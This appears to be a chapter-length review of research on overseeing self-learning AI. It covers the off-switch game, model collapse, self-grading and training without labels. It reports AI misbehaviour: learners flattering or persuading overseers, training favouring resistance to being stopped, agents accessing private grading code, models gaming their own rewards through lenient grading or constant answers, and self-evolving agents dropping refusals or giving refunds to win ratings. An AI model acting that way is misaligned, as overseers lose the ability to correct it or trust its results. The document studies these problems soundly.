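Even when control is possible in principle, someone has to exercise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the skill to do so, which they need most in an emergency.

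Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the controller reaches its limit. This resembles the adaptive autopilots whose gains drifted while the aircraft followed its route better than before. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

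Lawmakers often rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green found that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies ask. The policies may even cause harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and by letting agencies and suppliers shift blame to the human overseer. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

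*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. But in another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

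These examples fit the wider pattern that pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. To see how the loss can arise, suppose a spam filter gets 100 of 100,000 verdicts wrong. A reviewer corrects 90 of those mistakes but also overturns 1% of the correct verdicts, which adds 999 new mistakes. The total rises from 100 to 1,009, even though the reviewer is right about 99% of the time.

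The experiments have limited relevance to overseers, because most of them tested whether people and AI could answer questions better together. An overseer who can only stop a system or restore an earlier version doesn't have to judge every answer. The mail provider could have its reviewer check only the verdicts that users dispute, or a random sample used to decide whether to restore last week's filter. The reviewer would then have far fewer chances to overturn correct verdicts.

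### The off-switch game

A capable learner may also have incentives to accept or avoid oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines these incentives in a simple model of a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

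Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

$$0.6\times 10 - 0.4\times 10 = 2$$

on average. If the person always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth $0.6\times 10 = 6$. The robot does better by leaving the off switch in the person's hands, because the person knows something that it doesn't.

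Real overseers make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks a good action with probability $e$ and wrongly allows a bad one with the same probability, deferring is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4\,e\times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot's expected payoff from deferring to them is 5. At an error rate of 40%, the payoff falls to 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better by ignoring the person.

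More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the action is good. Deferring is then worth $10(p-e)$ and acting at once $10(2p-1)$, so deferring is better only while

$$e < 1-p$$

A robot has a reason to defer to an overseer only if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot would be acting on its own. If the robot is 95% sure of its action, the overseer must err less than 5% of the time.

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but a self-learning system may have drifted. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6, but the robot now estimates it at 0.95, and the overseer errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5, so the robot needs oversight but, because of the drift, sees no reason to accept it.

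An off switch is therefore safer if it works regardless of what the learner calculates. The Simplex monitor, which hands control to a simple backup before the system becomes unrecoverable, works this way as long as the learner can't reach the monitor or change its measurements.

### How a learner can shape its overseer

The game treats the overseer's error rate as fixed, but a learner can change it. If people's approval is the learning signal, training reinforces whatever wins approval, including flattery and confident mistakes, even if the learner has no plan to deceive anyone. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

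Suppose that, in the off-switch game, the robot's proposals become so persuasive that the person approves all of them. The bad actions then go ahead along with the good ones, and the value of deferring falls from 6 to 2, the same value the robot would achieve without an overseer. Yet a person would be on record as approving every action.

A learner can also change the conditions in which people judge it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe how a recommendation system changes what its users do, and so changes the data from which it learns. Training normally searches for parameters that minimise a fixed measure of error. Here the measure depends on the current parameters, so it changes as the system learns. The more influence a system has, the stronger this effect. Maier and colleagues leave the effect out of their main argument because they consider research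 on it too preliminary.

Maier and colleagues mainly argue that strong optimisation favours systems that resist oversight. Suppose an overseer stops a coding agent in one run out of ten, and a stopped run gets no reward. A version that avoided being stopped would get about 11% more reward, so training would favour it even if nobody wanted it to resist. Developers could weaken this particular incentive by leaving stopped runs out of the training data. But Maier and colleagues think that developers can't reliably specify a counteracting pressure or train it into a system, and can't tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that capable agents tend to preserve themselves and gain abilities whatever their goals are. Some researchers they cite dispute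 this assumption.

A learner may target the system that scores it instead of trying to influence a person. METR and OpenAI found that agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored, and that some had gained access to its settings and private grading code. An evaluator on a separate computer is outside the learning loop only as long as the learner cannot access that computer.

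People may also become unable to use the control they have. Yampolskiy quotes several writers who fear that society will depend on machines too heavily to turn them off. On a smaller scale, if a spam filter works very well, a mail provider may dismiss the staff who handled spam reports. When the filter later drifts, the provider can still switch it off, but its customers would then receive all the spam.

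### Lower risk without a guarantee

An overseer who sometimes fails can still be worth having. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99, but causes a disaster worth −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth slightly less than nothing, at −0.1. With an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the average value is

$$0.99\times 0.9\times 10 - 0.01\times 0.1\times 1000 = 7.91$$

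The overseer wrongly blocks a tenth of the good actions, but the risk of disaster falls from 1% to 0.1%. This is a better trade-off than in the off-switch example because a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

If the system takes 100 such actions and the outcomes are independent, the overseer reduces the chance of at least one disaster from 63% to about 10%. After 1,000 actions, the chance is back at 63%. The overseer lets the system take ten times as many actions at the same total risk, which is valuable but isn't a guarantee. The calculation also assumes that the overseer stays as accurate on the thousandth action as on the first, despite boredom and anything the learner does to win approval.

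*Position* (2026) argues for keeping AI systems controllable and treats oversight as the last line of defence. Alignment makes unsafe behaviour less likely, and control lets people intervene when it happens anyway. The paper proposes requiring developers to show that a high-risk system remains governable after its goals or actions begin to diverge from what people intended. It also acknowledges that control mechanisms may add new failure modes, and that people may disagree about who has the authority to interrupt a system.

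Yampolskiy would answer that a lower risk isn't enough when the disaster is human extinction. Whether it is enough depends on what the system can do. A mail provider can tolerate an overseer who misses some of the filter's mistakes, because it can restore yesterday's filter and apologise for the lost mail. An overseer's failures may be a reason not to build a system that could do irreversible harm on a large scale, and Ellen does conclude that people should restrict AI development. But those failures aren't a reason to run the same system without an overseer.

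## Does a model always get worse when it learns from its own output?

The five positions disagree first about whether a model always gets worse when it learns from its own output. If it does, a self-learning system must have something from outside its loop, and the only open question is what. Researchers have tested this mainly on generative models, which produce text or images, by training each generation on the output of the one before. This can cause a loss of quality or variety, called model collapse. Whether it happens depends largely on what the trainers do with the old data.

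### A language model retrained on its own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation of the model on these continuations. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

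The model's perplexity (higher is worse) was 115 before it was trained on the articles and 34 afterwards. When later generations were trained without any of the original data, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which made them clearly worse than the first generation but still better than a model not trained on the articles. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

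Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first retrained generation placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

The 0% version trained for five passes over the data and the 10% version for ten, so the difference in their results may not come only from the share of real text. The researchers also generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which may itself have caused some of the narrowing. The prompts came from the original articles in every generation, so the models still received real text even when they trained on none of it.

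The theory in the paper covers a more extreme case. Its general model lets each generation learn from a mixture of the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data, but the theorems set the last two shares to zero. (The article originally misstated which shares were zero. *Author Correction*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), fixed the error.) If each generation learns only from the newest model's output and fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples, the curve's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

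The variance tends to shrink even though each estimate of it is correct on average, because the errors multiply. An estimate 50% too high followed by one 50% too low leaves $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the original. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls to a little over a third of its true value after 100 generations.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

New AI text is added to the old text on the internet. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding to it. They used language models with 9 to 125 million parameters and trained each generation from scratch, beginning with TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The error on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation when model-written stories replaced the earlier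 data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier stories.

The "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. They helped because they came from outside this loop, not because people had written them. Having more data explains only part of the benefit. When each generation trained on an equally large dataset written entirely by the latest model, quality still declined, though more slowly.

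A linear regression shows where the difference comes from. Let $w^*$ be the true relationship between inputs and outputs, and $\hat w_n$ the estimate in generation $n$. Each generation labels the same inputs using its own estimate plus random noise. If the next generation trains only on those labels, it recovers the previous estimate with a new error added:

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$$

If it keeps all $n$ batches, its estimate is the average of the estimates that each batch would give separately. The older $n-1$ batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the new one gives $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$, so

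$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + \hat w_{n-1} + e_n}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. If the first generation's expected squared error is $V$, replacement gives $nV$ after $n$ generations, while accumulation gives

$$V\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.64\,V$$

With an equally large dataset made only by the latest model, the terms are $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, and their sum has no limit. As multiples of $V$, the errors are:

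| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows without limit | grows without limit | 1.64 |

Under accumulation, the original data make up only 1% of the total by the hundredth generation, yet the error has almost stopped growing, though it never falls. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds the same pattern in a related model, where the error eventually rises with every generation but approaches a finite limit.

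Accumulation also worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, and the error rose even when they kept all the data, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major respects, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A model's average error can therefore stay stable while it loses rare features, which in a medical chatbot might include the advice to call an ambulance.

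### A fixed training budget

Keeping all the data also means that each generation takes more compute to train than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that needs less compute, where all data accumulate but each generation trains on a random subset of constant size. In five settings, from bell curves to small language models, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

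Nobody has shown that it always does. In a simulation in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), full accumulation approaches the limit of 1.64, while the fixed-subset rule seems to settle at a higher value, though it may still be rising very slowly. As the pool fills with synthetic data, a random subset contains fewer of the original examples.

For full accumulation, Kazdan and colleagues worked out exactly what happens to a bell curve. With $n$ samples per generation, the expected variance settles at

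$$\sigma_0^2\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the true variance. For $n = 100$ this is 98.4% of the true value, and it stays there however many generations follow. Replacement with the same sample size would eventually leave nothing.

In another experiment, they tested when synthetic data help. They trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers to users' requests. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about as many synthetic ones improved the result. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the result worse, and training on real examples alone could work better than training on ten times as many real examples mixed with synthetic ones.

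### An error floor that more data can't remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use a stricter definition, by which a model has already collapsed if more training data no longer improve it. In a linear regression with $d$ unknowns, $n$ training examples and noise $\sigma^2$, they find a test error of about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share of the data and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't.

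Suppose there are 100 unknowns, $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, and a tenth of the data is synthetic. With 10,000 examples, each term is 0.01. With a million examples, the first term falls to 0.0001 but the second is still 0.01, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the synthetic data. Reducing the synthetic share to 1% would lower the second term to 0.0001, which is only a hundredth of the first term at 10,000 examples. This fits the finding that synthetic data do the most harm where real data are plentiful.

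Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem, because with enough data the best weight is close to zero. In tests with GPT-2, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. Dohmatob and colleagues expected an eventual plateau, but the experiment didn't reach one.

This is compatible with the results on accumulation, because a model's error can stay stable over generations and still remain above the level it would reach with real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows with the number of generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it still falls as the dataset grows.

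The floor also assumes that the synthetic data come from a source whose faults stay the same. A learner that trains on its own output may improve, and its synthetic data then improve with it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for bell curves. Each new batch contains real and synthetic samples that the trainer can't tell apart, as when a developer collects text from the web, and all batches accumulate. If $r_t$ is the real share of the batch added in round $t$, $n_t$ the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ the total including it, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

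$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

With equal batches, the new batch in round $t$ makes up roughly $1/t$ of the archive. Any constant real share is enough, even 1%, because the sum of $0.01/t$ grows without bound. A real share that falls as $1/t$ would be enough in the simpler mixture model of Zenil and colleagues, but it is too small here because the archive dilutes every new batch. Even with a share that is too small, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value in the first round.

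But convergence can be very slow. If at least half of each batch is real, the squared error falls about as fast as with real data only. If a tenth is real, it falls roughly as $t^{-0.2}$, so halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer therefore see a practical use for methods that detect and remove synthetic data.

### Filtering by an imperfect verifier

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, using a verifier that may be a person, a program or a stronger model. Yi, Liu and colleagues study imperfect verifiers in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). In their regression model, the verifier accepts an example only if it is close enough to what the verifier's own parameters $\theta_c$ would predict. The learner receives only the accepted examples, not $\theta_c$.

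Over many rounds, the learner nevertheless converges to $\theta_c$. The expected squared distance between them obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta^k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta^0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

with $\rho$ below 1, and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence without changing where it ends. Without a verifier there is no such pull, so larger samples can limit the noise but can't make the learner better.

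Suppose a program estimates a temperature that is really 20°C, starting from 18°C, and the verifier's verdicts centre on 21°C. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 21°C, the first five estimates are 18.6, 19.1, 19.5, 19.8 and 20.0. The fifth is almost exactly right, but later estimates keep rising towards 21°C, which is one degree too warm. Somebody with a thermometer could stop the program after the fifth round, but the verifier would keep approving the later estimates.

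Experiments on images support this. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, its output degraded severely. But the best verifier had learned from all 60,000 digits, so its ratings gave the generator information about images the generator had never seen. With verifiers trained on fewer digits, the generator's output stopped improving early or got worse.

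In another test, a small language model summarised news articles and retrained on its best summaries, which the researchers chose by comparing them with reference summaries. It improved for several rounds and then levelled off. A version without this filter didn't collapse, and its score fluctuated around the starting value over 15 rounds. One likely reason is that the model always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling added no errors. The real articles also gave it the same starting material each round.

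### When accuracy improves and safety declines

Nearly all of these results concern accuracy or variety. The broadest study of safety is *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025). They use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, and they tested changes to four parts of an agent: its underlying model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

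Language models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became less safe in every case. The decline was gradual in a run of 200 training steps. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that a network loses safe behaviour that its training data leave out. The decline supports this assumption, because the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that operates a computer also stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing websites it had previously avoided. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe replies only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

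Memory can have the same effect without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of solving ordinary programming problems and storing the strategies it had used, it refused 54.4%. Instructing it to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved steadily for the first 50. Some time later, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds to get good ratings. In a medical example, an agent with a memory of reassurance having worked before told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

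An automatic search for a better coding workflow reduced refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The search produced a harmless-looking workflow that only generated three answers and selected one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

The evidence about tools shows high rates of carelessness, but it doesn't show that safety declined, because Shao and colleagues don't compare these rates with those of agents that couldn't reuse tools. When agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then met a similar but riskier task, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When they examined public software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of the software, though telling it to check for safety raised its rejection rate to 69.0%.

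*SEABench* later filled part of this gap by comparing self-evolving agents with unevolved ones, and found more safety failures among the evolved agents. As with those agents, isolation can't explain all of the declines Shao and colleagues measured. The workflow search used the results of running code, and the service agent used customers' ratings, but this evidence concerned success at the task, not safety.

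### Were the stable loops isolated?

Few of the loops in these experiments were isolated from outside data, even among those that got worse. Shumailov and colleagues took their prompts from real articles, and the summarising model read real news in every round. The bell-curve models come closest to isolation, because no outside data enters after the first sample. Their result depends on the update rule. They lose their variance if each round's data replaces the earlier data, but preserve almost all of it if the earlier data is kept.

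The second of these loops counts as isolated only if its archive is part of the learner, and the same condition applies to a stored copy of the original model. If the archive is part of the learner, the claim that every isolated learner must keep getting worse is false. Either way, the loop can't detect that its first sample was unrepresentative. The learners that moved closer to the truth also received fresh real data or a verifier's judgments, and with a biased verifier they got only as close to the truth as the verifier was.

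None of these rules requires a person to watch each round. Li and colleagues conclude from much of the same evidence that designers must decide which original data to keep. For safety, that would mean keeping examples of safe behaviour, which is harder with an agent than with a series of language models. Shao and colleagues point out that a self-evolving agent generates its own experience as it works, so its developers have little opportunity to add such examples to what it learns from.

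## Can a model's own judgement replace an outside check?

In the experiments with filtered data, the verifier usually had information that the learner lacked. But many developers would prefer a model to grade its own output, because correct labels are expensive and nobody may know the answers to the hardest problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object by asking why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place.

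### Why self-grading can work

One reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only one multiplication to confirm that 89 and 97 do.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a single answer doesn't show everything it has learned. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single answer is probably wrong, but the most common of 100 answers is almost certainly right. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school maths problems from the GSM8K set, it solved 76.7% with one answer each, 82.5% with a vote among three answers and 88.2% with a vote among nine.

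Voting adds no information about the problem. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. But where selection helps, the model can train on the answers it selected so that its single answers become as good as its selected ones, then repeat the process.

### The solver–verifier gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how far this can go. They let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about an answer it gives directly, as a solver. $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the answer it selects after writing several and scoring them, as a verifier. Lower values are better, and the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives the improvement:

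$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG-b)$$

Time $t$ counts passes through the training questions, and the other letters are constants, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$ because the solver improves faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b)$$

so the gap shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, and both kinds of improvement stop when it gets there. The solver's final uncertainty is

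$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G(0)-\frac bk\right)$$

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, $b$ is zero, and $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$. Both then end at 0.4. If the verifier starts at 0.5 instead, both end at 0.25, so a model that begins as a better judge can improve further. If each pass closes half of the remaining gap, five passes produce 97% of the possible improvement.

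Sun and colleagues assumed these equations and fitted them to data, instead of deriving them from how networks learn. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the curves fit ten passes of training closely. A low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but accuracy on the training questions rose as well. In a second version, the model also trained on a limited number of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model:

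| Model and problem set | At the start | Self-training only | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The outside answers helped most on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.5%, well above both small models. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.2%, and the small models scored almost as high without its help.

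According to the theory, the total amount of outside data affects the result but its timing hardly does. The figures in the last column are averages over runs that received the data in the first pass, evenly throughout, or in the eighth pass. On MATH, the Llama model reached 53.5% with early data and 51.3% with late data. Sun and colleagues consider the differences due to timing slight, but this one is about two-thirds as large as the average benefit of having the data at all.

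### Asking a model to correct itself

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction without training the model. They told it to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this method, but they had used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4, a stronger model, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA.

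The gain on CommonSenseQA required very little judgement. Each question has five options, so if GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining options, trying up to twice, it would have fixed half of its errors and scored 87.9%. Most of the gain came from the true answers, even though they were used only to decide when to stop.

Letting copies of a model criticise each other didn't solve the problem either. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in total, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A simple vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. These models are now several generations old, and the experiments instructed them to correct answers rather than training them to do so, so the results don't show how well current models can correct themselves.

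### Rewarding the most common answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model using majority votes among its own answers. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. Every answer that matched the most common answer to the same problem earned a reward, whether or not it was correct.

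When trained on two of the three problem sets, the model did about as well on separate competition problems as a version trained on true answers. On the third and hardest set, 17,398 problems called DAPO, it did about as well at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Performance also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier sets. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training.

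After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its answer.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to keep the true answers to 1% of the problems (about 174) and stop training when accuracy on these began to fall. Another was to train on the original model's most common answers, collected once and never updated. Training then remained stable and achieved similar accuracy, so a fixed standard can prevent collapse even if it contains nothing the model didn't already know. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably.

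He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later decline. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the current model. If each round of training found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

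$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\lambda}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $e^{1/\lambda} = 2$, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 57%, 73%, 84%, 91% and 96% over five rounds. Real updates achieve only part of the increase in each round, and the theorem assumes that the most common answer stays the same. The formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. Training therefore helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right and makes its errors more persistent on the others.

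He et al. trained a small Qwen model with five different rewards based on agreement or confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but the failures differed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because each additional word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because a repeated word is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

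Training also collapsed within 600 steps when it used 512 or more problems, but not when it used 32 or 128. With few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each. All its attempts at a problem then earn the same reward, so it has nothing more to learn from them. When there are many problems, a habit that raises the reward on all of them, such as always answering "0", becomes easier to learn than the mathematics. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the parameters that all problems share, because updating them on one problem changes the answers to others.

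Higher accuracy doesn't always show that the model judged its answers well. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems for which almost all of its most common answers were wrong still improved on other problems. One explanation is that training made the model more consistent in general, which helps wherever its most common answer is right. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* also cites evidence that even random rewards improve some models.

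The problem persists in later studies. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that rewards for agreement or confidence eventually failed in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. Even that model remained stable only when rewarded by majority vote, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without labels works.

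### When the model also writes the questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also had the model supply its own problems. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, answers each ten times. The Challenger earns the highest reward when the Solver's most common answer makes up half of its answers, since the question is then neither too easy nor too hard. The Solver trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct.

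A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored best in the first round. VentureBeat reported that the share of correct labels among those the Solver learned from, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, so this drop doesn't show that the Solver was getting worse.

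A small amount of labelled data can reverse this trend. The system in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with a small set of problems with known answers and then labels the rest itself. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even though it moved on to harder problems.

Some systems without labels also improve for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images was still improving in its fifth round. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about aerial images improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and then began to level off. It continued to improve when the researchers kept adding new questions, which brought in outside information even though they came without answers.

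### Always-yes collapse

A model can also grade its answers against a written list of requirements. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's model Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements. Before training, another model turned each instruction into a checklist. If the instruction asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of the three earns two-thirds of the full reward.

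When the same model writes and grades the answers, it can increase its reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient grader. Both changes affect the same parameters, and the reward does not favour better answers over lenient grading. In a run without safeguards, the model began approving almost everything. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a simple program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

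Dash and colleagues added two safeguards. They trained the model as a grader on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent answers where repeated gradings clearly agreed. They also penalised approvals of individual checklist items in answers that had not passed the whole checklist. With both safeguards, the model reached 77.0%. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still have worked after 400. The first safeguard also relied on outside evidence, since it used known verdicts.

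Separate graders worked much better. Two larger models used as graders raised the score to 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps, and a program that checked the requirements exactly raised it to 88.9%. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader prevented the collapse but left the score almost unchanged, at 73.8% after 200 steps. In the maths experiment, frozen labels did help, because each came from a vote and was more accurate than a typical single answer.

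Self-grading is more promising when checking is very easy. He and colleagues trained models on number puzzles, such as making 98 from 25, 4 and 2 (25 × 4 − 2). The model checked its own solutions. After about 200 steps, its verdicts became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own grading. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's real performance kept improving. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues count these verdicts as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic determine the right answer. But the model still had to apply those rules correctly, which a calculator would do more reliably.

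### Choosing labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a model's judgement in a different way, by looking for a set of labels that are consistent with one another. The method works as follows:

1. The model labels every example, and a program changes labels that contradict each other. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct.
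2. The program divides the examples into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels this one.
3. The program again removes contradictions, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The model trains on the final labels.

The second step is likely to remove an error that doesn't fit the general pattern, because the other labels don't predict it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched training on true labels, using only unlabelled questions and a model not previously trained on the task.

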